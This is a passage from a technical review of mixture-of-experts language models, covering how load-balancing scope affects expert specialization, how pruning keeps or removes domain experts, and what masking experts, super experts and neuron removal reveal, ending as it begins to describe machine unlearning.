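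These results suggest that the way load-balancing loss was calculated may be another reason early studies found little routing by domain. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) reports that OpenMoE calculated this loss on small portions of the batch, while Qwen3 uses the global batch. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes using global-batch balancing to encourage specialization, and *EMO* (2026) also uses it.

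The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* found that experts specialized more in a model that balanced its load with a bias instead of a loss. Qiu and colleagues found that the bias method also needs to balance load across many sequences. In their smallest model, perplexity with this method fell from 8.521 to 8.080 when the balancing covered 512 sequences instead of four. The number of sequences covered may therefore explain much of the apparent advantage of removing the loss.

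Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured specialization mainly by how often the router selected each expert. They did not examine what the experts compute or what happens when experts are removed. The models with global-batch balancing had stronger routing preferences and performed better, but this does not prove that the stronger preferences improved performance.

### A testbed with known domains

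Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, tested the effect of scope in a setting where the ideal domain routing is easy to define. The domains were eight languages with different scripts, such as Korean, Hebrew and Thai, and the text was Wikipedia articles in equal amounts from each. The model had one mixture-of-experts layer with 32 experts and used four per token, so each language could have its own group of four.

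For comparison, they built a reference router that sent tokens to the experts for their language, but only the half of the tokens that a classifier could assign most confidently to a language. The model routed the rest, such as digits and punctuation, freely. It predicted text better with this router than with any of the learned routers. Forcing every token to go to its language's experts gave the worst result, so even domains this distinct benefit from sharing experts for some tokens.

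The researchers then trained 98 versions of the model, varying the balancing method, its strength and the number of sequences it covered, from one to 64. They measured specialization as routing purity:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_d \frac{f_{i,d}}{f_i}$$

Here f_{i,d} is the fraction of expert i's load that comes from language d, counting only language-specific tokens. An expert whose tokens are 70 percent Thai contributes 0.7 to the average. If every expert received all eight languages equally, the purity would be 0.125.

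They also measured utilization, the sum of min(fᵢ, 1/N) over the experts. It is 1 for an even load and 0.5 if half the experts share all the tokens equally.

When balancing covered only one sequence, weakening it increased purity but reduced utilization almost in proportion. Balancing over more sequences allowed both purity and utilization to be high. The four balancing methods differed little when they covered enough sequences, which agrees with Qiu and colleagues. Limiting how many tokens each expert could accept also reduced purity, because no expert processed the excess tokens.

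Versions with a better combination of purity and utilization usually predicted the multilingual text better (rank correlation −0.80 with validation loss). For the same configurations trained on an ordinary mix of text, the correlation with the testbed measurements was only −0.28. Purity by language may therefore matter less when the training text isn't clearly divided by language.

They also trained 9.6-billion-parameter models on the ordinary mix, balancing load over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilization was about 0.96 in all of them, but the models balanced over more sequences predicted text better, especially scientific and mathematical text. Falke and colleagues attribute this to better specialization, but they did not measure purity in these larger models. The testbed provides direct evidence that scope affects specialization by language, but only indirect evidence that it affects specialization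 by subject.

### Why a shared subject may disappear from routing

Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how balancing limits the router. Proposition 2 writes each hidden state in a batch as

$$x_i = \mu + \xi_i$$

where μ is the part that all the tokens share and ξᵢ is the part specific to each token, which averages out to zero. In a batch of code, μ could include whatever marks the text as code. In a batch from many domains, that information would differ between tokens and belong to ξᵢ.

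The proposition uses a simplified loss, the squared distance between the router's average probabilities and a uniform distribution:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{softmax}(Rx_i) - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\right\rVert^2$$

Here n is the number of tokens and **1** is a vector of ones. When the scores are small, the softmax is approximately 1/N plus 1/N times each score's difference from the average score. Averaging over the tokens removes the ξᵢ terms and leaves only the effect of μ. The loss is therefore close to its minimum only if

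$$R\mu \approx c\,\mathbf{1}$$

for some number c. The shared part must add the same amount to every expert's score, and so cannot affect the choice. In the four-expert router from the first section, a shared part of (1, 0) would add 2, 0, 1 and −1 to the scores and favour expert 1 on every token. Training on this loss would remove that preference.

The proof assumes the simplified loss and small scores. Real training also rewards accurate prediction, so Wang and colleagues expect the router to weaken the shared directions but not eliminate them. In GPT-OSS-20B, hidden states within a sequence become more alike in deeper layers, but the router's scores do not become correspondingly more alike after layer 11. The router also responds less to the main shared direction than to others.

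They did not find this suppression in Trinity-Mini or Moonlight, two models trained without a balancing loss. However, both models were also trained with a different optimizer, the procedure that updates a model's parameters, and Trinity-Mini's hidden states did not become more alike with depth. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of the loss.

Proposition 2 might explain why balancing over a few sequences reduces specialization. If each small batch has its own subject, the shared part keeps changing, and the router may never learn to use the directions that distinguish subjects. Wang and colleagues suggest this explanation but trained no models to test it.

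Lasy and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why experts serve unrelated topics. A small batch contains few broad domains, so balancing makes the router spread each domain over many experts. If this happens for every domain, each expert must also accept tokens from many domains. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it either. It also depends on how much text the balancing loss covers, which can be much less than the training batch. They note that OLMoE trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which would include many domains if the balancing covered the whole batch. To test whether small batches are responsible, one could count the topics per expert in models that differ only in whether balancing covers few or many sequences.

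## Keeping only one domain's experts

If a small group of experts is enough for a domain such as medicine or coding, a developer can delete the rest and still have a model that works in that domain. Researchers have tested this on ordinary models, which, unlike EMO, were not trained to let subsets of their experts work alone. In some large models, half of the experts are enough for almost full performance, and there is usually more than one such half.

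### Scoring and deleting experts

To prune a model, the researcher first runs the calibration data through the full model and records, for every layer, which experts the router picks, the weights it assigns them and their outputs. The researcher then scores the experts, keeps the top ones in each layer and deletes the others, along with their rows in the router. The router still picks k of the remaining experts for every token, so pruning saves memory without reducing the computation per token.

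*Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes for a token: all the experts the router would have picked survive, some survive, or none do and only substitutes process the token. DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256 experts, and a random half would contain all eight for only about one token in 290 at each layer. Pruning can therefore succeed only if the scores identify the experts that the domain uses, or if the substitutes are good enough.

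Different ways of scoring experts can rank the same experts differently. Suppose expert A runs on 500 calibration tokens, always with a router weight of 0.1 and an output vector of length 4. Expert B runs on 150 tokens with a weight of 0.2 and an output of length 10, and expert C runs on 20 tokens with a weight of 0.5 and an output of length 6.

| Score | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
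| Selection frequency (number of tokens) | 500 | 150 | 20 |
| Total router weight | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Total of weight × output length | 200 | 300 | 60 |
| Average of weight × output length | 0.4 | 2 | 3 |

If there were room for only one expert, the first two rules would keep A, the third B and the fourth C.

The fourth rule is REAP, which Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) introduced in *REAP the Experts*. They derived it from the error that a deletion causes. When expert j is gone and the router promotes expert i in its place, the layer loses pⱼEⱼ(x) and gains p′ᵢEᵢ(x), where p′ᵢ is the substitute's weight and is no larger than pⱼ. The length of the difference is then at most

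$$p_j(x)\,\big(\lVert E_j(x)\rVert + \lVert E_i(x)\rVert\big)$$

Deleting an expert with a small weight and a small output therefore does little harm. Lasby and colleagues average only over the tokens on which an expert runs, to protect specialists that the router rarely picks but that contribute a lot. However, this average ignores how many tokens a deletion affects.

Another approach scores whole subsets of experts rather than individual ones, by measuring how much a layer's output changes when only that subset is kept. In *Not All Experts are Equal*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried all 28 ways of keeping six of the eight experts in each Mixtral layer and chose the one that changed the output least. Choosing 128 of 256 experts this way would take more than 10⁷⁵ evaluations per layer.

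### Earlier experiments

In *Task-Specific Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a small model with 32 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and such layers in two of its 12 blocks. While fine-tuning it on one task at a time, they repeatedly deleted experts with low router weight, and halfway through they deleted all but one in each layer. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the full model averaged 86.80, the pruned models 86.16 and an ordinary model without experts 85.32. The pruned models thus kept a little over half of the full model's advantage over the ordinary one.

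The surviving expert kept training through the second half of the fine-tuning, so it may have learned the task only then. When the researchers deleted experts more slowly and left little time for this further training, the average fell to 84.63, below that of the ordinary model.

Lu and colleagues pruned Mixtral 8x7B without further training. They calibrated the pruning on either web text (C4) or competition mathematics problems (MATH), then tested on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The full model scored 58.6 percent on GSM8K.

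| Experts kept per layer | Random | Calibrated on C4 | Calibrated on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 36.4% | 41.0% | 51.3% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.7% | 24.9% | 37.1% |

Mathematical calibration data clearly helped, but keeping even the best half of the experts lost more than a third of the score. With six experts kept, the two kinds of data led to the same subset in only four of 32 layers, and about one would match by chance.

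On eight general tests, keeping Mixtral's six most frequently selected experts gave an average score of 60.8 percent, compared with 63.0 percent for keeping six random experts. How often Mixtral's router picks an expert is therefore a poor indicator of how much that expert contributes to performance.

### Half of DeepSeek-R1

The strongest evidence that a domain's experts are sufficient for that domain comes from Dong, Peng and colleagues' *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025). They pruned DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and DeepSeek-V3-0324, which does not. For each domain, they calibrated the pruning on only 25 questions and the model's own answers to them.

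Their method, EASY-EP, gives expert i the score

$$I_i = \sum_x p_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert\,\big(1 - \cos(x,\, x + y)\big)$$

where y is the combined output of the routed experts for that token. The last factor is near zero when the experts barely change the direction of the hidden state, so such tokens count for little.

Dong and colleagues kept 128 or 64 of the 256 routed experts in each layer and tested the pruned models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine, finance and computer operation. For each benchmark, they used a model pruned for that benchmark's domain. The table gives the average score.

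| Model, experts kept | Random | Frequency | Router weight | EASY-EP | All 256 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 128 | 17.4 | 31.6 | 56.5 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 64 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 8.8 | 45.2 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, 128 | 21.8 | 51.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, 64 | 3.5 | 31.7 | 37.7 | 49.2 | 54.1 |

(The paper prints identical coding scores for the router-weight rule in both models, so that column may contain copying errors.)

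With half of its experts, DeepSeek-R1 lost at most 3.3 points on any benchmark. It fit on one eight-processor machine instead of two and processed about three times as much text on the same amount of hardware. The science score may be slightly too high, because the calibration questions came from GPQA-Main, which contains the GPQA-Diamond questions used in the test.

Keeping a quarter of the experts was enough for some domains but not others. DeepSeek-R1 still scored 72.8 percent in competition mathematics (AIME 2024), compared with 77.1 for the full model. But on USMLE, a medical licensing exam, its score fell from 92.7 to 26.6 percent. DeepSeek-V3-0324, also with a quarter of its experts, kept 84.6 of its 87.5 percent on the same exam. Dong and colleagues suspect that pruning damages a reasoning model's ability to write long answers more than its knowledge. That would explain the medical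 result, but DeepSeek-R1 did well in competition mathematics, which also needs long answers.

### The same half on other domains

A subset of experts can preserve a model's performance in a domain without being specific to that domain. To check for this, Dong and colleagues also tested each subset, containing half of DeepSeek-R1's experts, on domains other than the one they had selected it for.

| Half chosen for | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | USMLE (medicine) |
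|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79.2% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 46.4% |
| Coding | 38.0% | 61.1% | 39.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 64.6% | 53.6% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| All six domains together | 75.9% | 57.6% | 70.4% | 91.2% |
| No domain (random) | 8.3% | 21.0% | 35.0% | 57.7% |
| Full model | 77.1% | 63.3% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

The choice of domain matters. A model that keeps only the half of its experts chosen for coding gets half of the full model's score in mathematics, and the half chosen for mathematics does worse in medicine than a random half. Related domains share more experts. For example, the half chosen for science retains 84 percent of the full model's score in mathematics.

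However, a single half of the experts, chosen for all six domains together, scores within a few points of the specialized halves on these four tests. Finance is an exception, with 58.0 percent against 78.8 for a half chosen for finance. In DeepSeek-V3-0324, the shared half's average over the eight benchmarks was even slightly higher than the full model's. Most of the performance that a specialized half preserves could therefore come from keeping experts that are useful in many domains and removing experts that matter little for any of the benchmarks.

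Keeping a random half of the experts is a weak baseline. It can fail because it removes experts the domain needs, or because it removes one of the few "super experts" that a model needs for every kind of text.

### Coding models with half their experts

Lasby and colleagues pruned models with between 21 billion and about 1 trillion parameters, also without retraining. The next table shows the results of keeping half of the experts in each layer. The calibration data was coding instructions for the two smaller models, plus examples of tool use and software repair for the two larger ones. The multiple-choice tests cover general knowledge and reasoning.

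| Model | Coding, full | Coding, half by frequency | Coding, half by REAP | Multiple choice, full | Multiple choice, half by REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.8% | 45.2% | 54.1% | 72.1% | 50.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0% | 30.8% | 51.5% | 74.7% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6% | 1.0% | 61.9% | 75.0% | 69.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.1% | 5.6% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 64.3% |

Three of the four models lost less than two points in coding, and all four lost more on the multiple-choice tests. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated REAP on C4 instead of code, the multiple-choice scores improved only slightly, so most of that loss comes from deleting so many experts rather than from choosing them with coding data.

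Even among the skills covered by the calibration data, the remaining experts preserved some better than others. Kimi-K2 kept its full score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but its tool-use score dropped from 66.6 to 56.4 percent.

REAP isn't always the best rule for choosing which experts to keep. When the researchers calibrated Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics and kept half of its experts, the model scored 86.5 percent on mathematics with experts selected by frequency and 85.7 percent with experts selected by REAP.

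### How calibration data change the outcome

Which experts are kept depends on the kind of calibration text as well as its subject. Dong and colleagues kept half of DeepSeek-R1's experts and varied the text used to choose them. Questions with the model's answers gave 79.2 percent on AIME 2024, answers alone 77.3 and questions alone 66.0. This fits the earlier evidence that routing on a prompt can differ from routing on the answer. Mathematical pretraining text gave only 29.3 percent.

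The score was zero with general web text, lower than with the random half. Lasby and colleagues also found that calibrating on C4 made coding accuracy collapse, in several cases to zero.

Averages over general text can hide a domain's preference for particular experts. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expert that receives 3.8 percent of a model's mathematical traffic and 2.4 percent of its coding traffic. Its average share is 3.1 percent, the same as every other expert's in a layer of 32, so it looks replaceable.

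Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mosaic Pruning*, report a particularly sharp loss in the instruction-tuned Mixtral. They applied Lu and colleagues' subset search with C4 as calibration data and tested the result on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The model scored 82.3 percent with six experts per layer and 1.2 percent with four. Their own method keeps a general core, groups the other experts by the kinds of text they handle well, and retains one from each group. With four experts per layer chosen this way, the model scored 71.3 percent.

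Hu and colleagues used calibration data from several domains for their own method, so the comparison changes both the data and the selection rule. They also ran the older search on the mixed data, but only with fewer deletions and on general tests, where Mixtral's average barely changed. They give no coding score for the unpruned model. The six-expert model that scored 82.3 percent on HumanEval scored 14.0 percent on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, which casts doubt on at least one of the evaluations. The collapse in coding fits the results for DeepSeek-R1 and REAP, but this experiment does not isolate its cause.

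The same sensitivity appears when researchers prune neurons instead of experts. Zhou and colleagues added up each neuron's importance across eleven domains and kept the highest-scoring neurons in each layer, regardless of where in the layer they were. With 75 percent of the neurons kept, six models retained 91 to 98 percent of their original performance, averaged over 13 tasks. With 50 percent kept, four of the models retained 83 to 88 percent, but GLM-4.7-Flash retained only 66 percent and Qwen3-30B-A3B only 61 percent.

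The calibration data covered eleven domains, so these figures are evidence about general compression, not about keeping a single domain. Zhou and colleagues also compared their method with REAP. On GLM-4.7-Flash with 75 percent kept, a variant of their method that protects neurons important to any one domain averaged 71.9 percent on eleven tasks, compared with 69.0 for REAP and 74.7 for the full model. REAP did better on Qwen3-30B-A3B with half kept, retaining 77 percent of performance.

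Much of Qwen3's loss depended on the calibration mix. When Zhou and colleagues again kept half of its neurons but calibrated only on the five domains with open-ended text, its MBPP score rose from 4.0 to 66.8 percent. Half of the neurons were therefore enough for much of its coding ability, but the first calibration mix had selected the wrong half for coding.

### Conflicting results in GPT-OSS-20B

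Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that perplexity on ordinary text, a common measure of how well a pruned model works, can be misleading. They removed 8 of the 32 experts in each layer of GPT-OSS-20B, then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) and accuracy on GSM8K and AIME 2025.

| Experts kept | Perplexity | GSM8K | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 126.0 | 88.9% | 76.7% |
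| 24 at random | 41.0 | 78.5% | 33.3% |
| 24 by router weight | 83.3 | 83.2% | 46.7% |
| 24 by REAP | 145.0 | 89.3% | 73.3% |

The random subset had by far the lowest perplexity but the worst performance in mathematics, while REAP had the highest perplexity and preserved that performance best. But in Mixtral, perplexity and accuracy worsened together.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to load balancing. They report that GPT-OSS-20B's balancing loss had a weight of 0.9, compared with about 0.001 for Mixtral, and that its router spreads probability almost evenly across experts. The router's average entropy per token is 4.54 bits out of a possible 5, compared with 2.23 out of 3 in Mixtral. If no expert stands out, router weights are little help in choosing which ones to delete. The explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways. The full model's perplexity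 of 126 on Wikipedia text is also very high, so that text may be a poor sample of what GPT-OSS-20B produces when it answers questions. Wang and colleagues also found that pruning this model did more harm on answers than on prompts.

Which subject lost more accuracy also depended on the scoring rule. With REAP, the model kept 73.3 percent on AIME 2025 but dropped from 64.5 to 47.7 percent on GPQA-Diamond. With the router-weight rule, it did much worse in mathematics, at 46.7 percent, but better in science, at 56.9 percent. The science difference is less certain than the mathematics difference because the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two science scores overlap.

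To balance the subjects, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues developed a method that repeatedly finds the domain that would lose the largest share of its routing and raises the scores of the experts that domain uses. The resulting model scored 65.5 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 63.3 percent on AIME 2025. In this model, 24 experts per layer are therefore sufficient for graduate-level science if they are chosen this way, though a researcher who tried only REAP might have concluded that 24 were too few.

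### Why a sufficient subset need not be unique

The half of DeepSeek-R1's experts chosen for mathematics is enough for mathematics, but the discarded half may be able to do it too. The scores rank experts by how much they contribute while the whole model is present, so an expert may score low only because it duplicates one that the router prefers.

Two results suggest that more than one subset of experts can be enough. In mathematics, the half of DeepSeek-R1's experts chosen for all domains scored within about three points of the specialized half. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned Mixtral models on mathematical problems. The models with six experts per layer then scored 79.5 percent on GSM8K whether the experts had been chosen with C4 or with MATH, although the two subsets differed in 28 of 32 layers. The full model scored 81.4 percent after the same training. The Mixtral result is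 weaker evidence because fine-tuning may have made up for what the remaining experts lacked, and any two sets of six experts from eight share at least four.

Keeping only one domain's experts may not remove a model's other abilities. With only the half of its experts chosen for mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 still scored 46.1 percent in coding, almost three quarters of the full model's score. This is a problem for a developer who wants to remove everything outside the chosen domain, but not for a hospital that just needs a smaller model that works for medicine.

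A researcher could test whether the discarded experts can also do mathematics by keeping only them. If the model then fails at mathematics but still works in other domains, the experts chosen for mathematics were necessary for it as well as sufficient.

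## Removing one domain's experts

To find out whether a model needs its mathematics experts, a researcher has to remove only those experts. The drop in mathematics performance shows how much the model relies on them for mathematics, and comparing it with the drops in other domains shows whether the effect is specific to mathematics. Several experiments have removed experts or parts of experts from ordinarily trained models, but most measure performance either in the target domain or in other domains, not both.

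### Masking an expert and zeroing its output

A researcher can mask an expert by setting its router score to minus infinity, so that the router selects the next-ranked expert instead. The researcher can also set the expert's output to zero. The router can then still select the expert, but the expert adds nothing and no other expert replaces it.

The four-expert layer from the first section shows the difference. It sent the token (1, 2) to experts 1 and 2. Suppose expert 3 is an exact copy of expert 1, so it also returns (3, 1) for this token.

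| Change | Experts that contribute | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | (1.69, 1.12) |
| Expert 1 masked | 2 and 3 | (0.07, 1.58) |
| Expert 1 zeroed | 2 | (−0.24, 0.47) |

With expert 1 masked, the softmax over the remaining scores gives expert 2 a weight of 0.665 and expert 3 a weight of 0.245. Even if expert 3 were a perfect copy of expert 1, it would not restore the original output, because its weight is 0.245 and expert 1's was 0.644.

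Zeroing an expert measures its direct contribution, while masking it measures what the model loses when other experts can take its place. Masking is therefore closer to deleting the expert. Both methods change the hidden states that reach later layers, so later routers may also select different experts.

### A test with controls

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 60 percent on each of three multiple-choice exams, in medicine, law and economics, with four options per question. A researcher chooses a set of experts for each subject, then masks one set at a time and gives the model all three exams each time.

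| Experts masked | Medicine | Law | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medicine set | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Law set | 58% | 49% | 57% |
| Economics set | 59% | 57% | 51% |
| Random set of the same size | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Equally busy set | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Guessing gives 25 percent, so the intact model is 35 points above chance on each exam. The share of this ability that a removal destroys is

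$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{score before} - \text{score after}}{\text{score before} - \text{chance}}$$

Masking the medicine set removes 29 percent (10/35) of the model's ability in medicine and 6 percent (2/35) in the other subjects. The effect is selective, but the experts aren't necessary, since the model keeps 71 percent of its medical ability without them. The correction for guessing matters most when comparing a multiple-choice exam with a task such as programming, where guessing earns no points.

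Masking the random set measures the harm from removing that many experts of any kind. It is a weak control because random experts may process few medical tokens. The equally busy set receives as many medical tokens as the medicine set, but its experts are not specialized for medicine. Masking it lowers the medicine score by 5 points, so about half of the medicine set's effect could come from disturbing that many routing choices.

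Removing experts can damage one domain more than another simply because the router sends them a larger share of that domain's tokens. Suppose a set of experts receives three times the share of medical tokens that it does of legal tokens. If each rerouted token did the same harm in both domains, removing the set would lower the medical score about three times as much as the legal score, even if the experts held no medical knowledge.

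A lower score can also have several causes. The model may have lost medical knowledge. It may be damaged more generally, so that it misreads questions or repeats itself in every subject. Or it may still have the knowledge but no longer give its answer in the form the scoring program expects, such as a single letter.

General damage should appear in the other columns of the table. A format problem should appear as unanswered questions or a score below chance, because guessing a letter for every question gets about a quarter of them right. The researcher can check for a format problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four options, or by asking about the same facts in a different format.

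### Masking the standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested how much the standing committee matters. These are the experts they had found near the top of the router's ranking in almost every domain. They masked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and ran the model on MMLU, covering 11 of the 26 layers that have experts, including the five in this table.

| Layer masked | Experts masked | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
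|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 1 | 2 | 19% | 46% | 35% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 19 | 4 | 7% | 56% | 37% |
| 21 | 1 | 5% | 58% | 37% |
| 26 | 2 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The share of correct answers fell to between 3 and 19 percent in all eleven layers, with the largest losses in the deepest ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committee is functionally important as well as often selected by the router.

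Lost knowledge cannot explain the size of the drop. With the committee in layer 26 masked, the model answered 62 percent of the questions. By guessing on those, it would have gotten about 16 percent of all the questions right, but it got only 3 percent. The model had probably stopped producing answers in the expected form, and the scoring program may have counted some malformed answers as wrong.

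Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not mask random or equally used experts for comparison. They renormalized the router's remaining weights but do not say whether other experts replaced the masked committee. They report no scores by domain, so the experiment cannot show whether the committee matters equally to medicine and law.

### Super experts

A few experts can matter to every domain for a reason unrelated to knowledge. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes experts whose outputs contain extremely large values. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three of these "super experts" among its 6,144 experts, one in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. Their largest output values are 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert exceeds 63.5.

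These values enter the hidden state and stay there through nearly all later layers. They support attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention from other tokens and are often at the start of a text. When Su and colleagues removed the three super experts, the extreme values disappeared and the attention sinks collapsed.

The next table compares this with removing randomly chosen experts, averaged over five runs. The last column corrects the published scores for guessing.

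| Test | Intact | Super experts removed | Random experts removed | Ability lost without super experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.6% | 42.4% | 89.8% | 53% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 59.6% | 39.3% | 59.5% | 59% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 77.8% | 56.0% | 77.8% | 41% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 70.6% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 41% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 79.5% | 76.1% | 79.5% | 6% |

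Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.70 to 59.86 without the super experts, compared with 8.71 without the random ones.

Su and colleagues conclude that super experts matter particularly for mathematics, because GSM8K lost the largest share of its raw score. Raw scores include marks earned by guessing, which are about a quarter of the total on HellaSwag and almost none on GSM8K. After correcting for guessing, HellaSwag lost a larger share than GSM8K. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral, at least one test of common sense or school science also lost more than GSM8K after the correction.

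Su and colleagues also found the same super experts whether they used web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics problems or programming tasks. A researcher who removed these experts and tested the model only on GSM8K could wrongly conclude that they were its mathematics experts. This mistake is easy to make with any method that ranks experts by the size of their outputs, so a test of domain experts should leave super experts out of both the domain set and the controls.

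In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten super experts lowered the average score on five reasoning tests from 75.6 to 1.8 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, the score fell from 71.5 to 5.1 percent. Guessing among the four options would score about 25 percent, so the model had mostly lost the ability to complete an answer. Perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, so it was again a misleading measure of the damage.

These results make the committee experiment harder to interpret. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, removing both super experts lowered the MMLU score from 55.0 to 41.8 percent, and removing random experts left it unchanged. Yet masking the single committee expert in layer 21, which is not a super expert, left only 5 percent of answers correct. Either that expert is more important than the super experts, or the masking procedure or the scoring made it look more important than it is.

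### Removing a domain's neurons

Zhou and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of removal by domain, but they removed neurons instead of whole experts. For each of their nine groups of texts, they zeroed the 10 percent of neurons in every layer that were most important to that group, then tested the model on tasks from the same domain. As a control, they zeroed a random 10 percent. These are some of the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with neurons chosen using open-ended text.

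| Neurons removed | Test | Intact | Domain's neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | HumanEval | 87.2% | 0.0% | 84.1% |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 76.4% | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| Chinese | C-Eval | 83.4% | 29.7% | 80.9% |
| Medicine | PubMedQA | 69.2% | 36.0% | 62.8% |

All six models scored at most 0.4 percent on two programming tests after their code neurons were removed, and at most 1.1 percent on GSM8K after their mathematics neurons were removed. Removing the domain's neurons did more harm than removing random ones in 94 of 96 comparisons. This is strong evidence that the models, as they currently work, need those neurons for code and mathematics. It doesn't show that other experts couldn't replace them, because the router can still pick an expert that has lost some of its neurons.

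The experiment does not test whether removing code neurons harms only coding, since Zhou and colleagues do not report how the model scores on medicine or Chinese without them. They did not exclude shared neurons from the sets, and most neurons in a typical set matter to more than one group. A score of zero on HumanEval could mean that the model can't program, or that it can't write anything long and coherent.

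Another of their controls shows how easily general damage can look like the loss of particular skills. Removing a random 25 percent of Qwen3-30B-A3B's neurons lowered its scores on HumanEval, MBPP and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, to at most 0.6 percent. Removing the least important 25 percent left those scores at 81 to 95 percent. On five tests with fixed answer options, the two removals differed by only 7 to 13 points. It is more likely that long, exact answers fail first when a model suffers general damage than that the randomly chosen neurons were responsible for code and mathematics.

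The effect of removing neurons for Chinese can depend on the format of the text used to choose them. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing neurons chosen using open-ended Chinese text lowered the score on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, from 84.4 to 76.8 percent. Removing the same number chosen using Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37.4 percent. Much of the larger loss may therefore come from damage to how the model handles exam questions, although in Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing either set lowered the score to near chance.

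The evidence for medicine is the weakest. PubMedQA consists of biomedical questions to be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", and a model that always answers "yes" scores 55.2 percent. The intact Qwen1.5-MoE scored only 14.6 percent, because it answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. Removing its neurons for open-ended medical text raised the score to 35.4 percent, but only because it then answered "no" to 481 questions. Zhou and colleagues rightly exclude this case from their conclusions. In the other five models, removing medical neurons lowered the score by between 4.8 and 38 points, and part of those losses could also come from a change in the answer each model gives most often.

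### Single experts in a small model

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*) tested both zeroing and masking single experts. Their language model has about 80 million parameters and eight layers with 1,024 tiny experts each. The router compares a token with each expert by cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two vectors. An expert's output is always a multiple of one fixed vector, so it raises or lowers the scores of a fixed list of words.

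After the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the intact model gave "brain" a probability of 15.6 percent. Zeroing one expert in layer 6 lowered this to 3.9 percent. In a separate experiment, masking an expert for words about time lowered their probability by 34 percent on relevant prompts. Masking an expert for place names lowered the probability of its words by 23 percent. Masking experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely picked them on the test prompts.

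The substitutes thus did not make up for the first two experts, but most of the probability remained, so neither expert was necessary for its category. Masking random experts changed nothing, but this is a weak control because the router picks any given expert for only about 1 percent of tokens, and masking an unused expert has no effect.

Ternovtsii and Bilak also replaced the output vector of an expert for place names. This lowered the probability of geographic words by 46 percent on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts. This effect was selective, but for a category of words, which is much narrower than a subject such as geography. They caution that their results may not extend to models with billions of parameters, whose experts are far more complex.

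### Languages and subjects

The clearest example of selective removal in a large model involves languages. Chen, Cai and colleagues tested a model on the same mathematics problems in every language. When they masked Swahili's early experts, the model lost much of its ability to work in Swahili, but its performance in the other languages hardly changed, so it had kept its ability in mathematics.

No experiment described above shows that removing a set of experts from an ordinarily trained model can take away one subject, such as medicine, law, mathematics or code, and leave the others intact. Wang, Xu and colleagues removed experts that serve many domains, as did Su and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues tested only the domain whose neurons they had removed. Models such as DEMix and Monet are different because researchers designed them with separable experts.

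### Unlearning and the router's shift

Training some experts to fail on a subject has come closer to a selective loss than removing them. Machine unlearning is further training that makes a model worse on a "forget set", such as text about biological weapons, and tries to preserve its performance on a "retain set" of other text. It minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$$

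where the first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the second rises if it gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets the balance.

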